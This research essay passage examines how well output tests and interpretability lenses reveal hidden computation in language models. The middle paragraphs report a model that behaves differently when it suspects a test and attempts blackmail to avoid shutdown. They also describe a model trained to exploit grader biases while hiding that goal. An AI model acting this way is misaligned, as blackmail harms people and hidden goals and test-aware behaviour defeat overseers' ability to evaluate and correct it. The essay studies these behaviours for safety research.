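Estimates of low intrinsic dimension undermine the argument from width, but they don't show that little computation happens in directions weakly aligned with the output vocabulary. A curve like that ring can twist through many dimensions, and different later components may respond to different stretches of it. The estimates also describe only the states produced by a particular set of texts.

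How much an output test reveals also depends on what it observes. The unembedding has almost no exact null space, so a complete list of logits would normally be enough to reconstruct the normalised final state. An evaluator usually sees only the chosen token. But every further token is another observation, as Guda notes in connection with written reasoning, and every further prompt can reveal activity that had no effect before. Thousands of varied conversations therefore reveal much more about a model than a single answer does.

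Such tests can still miss behaviour for reasons unrelated to width. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the team removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", those remarks fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. Removing the vectors may have caused part of this change just by stopping the model from writing such words, since its later reasoning builds on its earlier text. Even so, the unmodified model's actions did not reveal the tendency to blackmail.

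Another experiment used a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to hide this goal. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. An analyst who relied on the unembedding alone would have missed them.

Neither experiment compares models of different sizes. To test Guda's claim about scale, researchers would have to make equally large changes, of a kind that occurs naturally, inside models of several widths. They would then have to confirm that later layers respond to these changes and count how many remain undetectable across a broad set of prompts.
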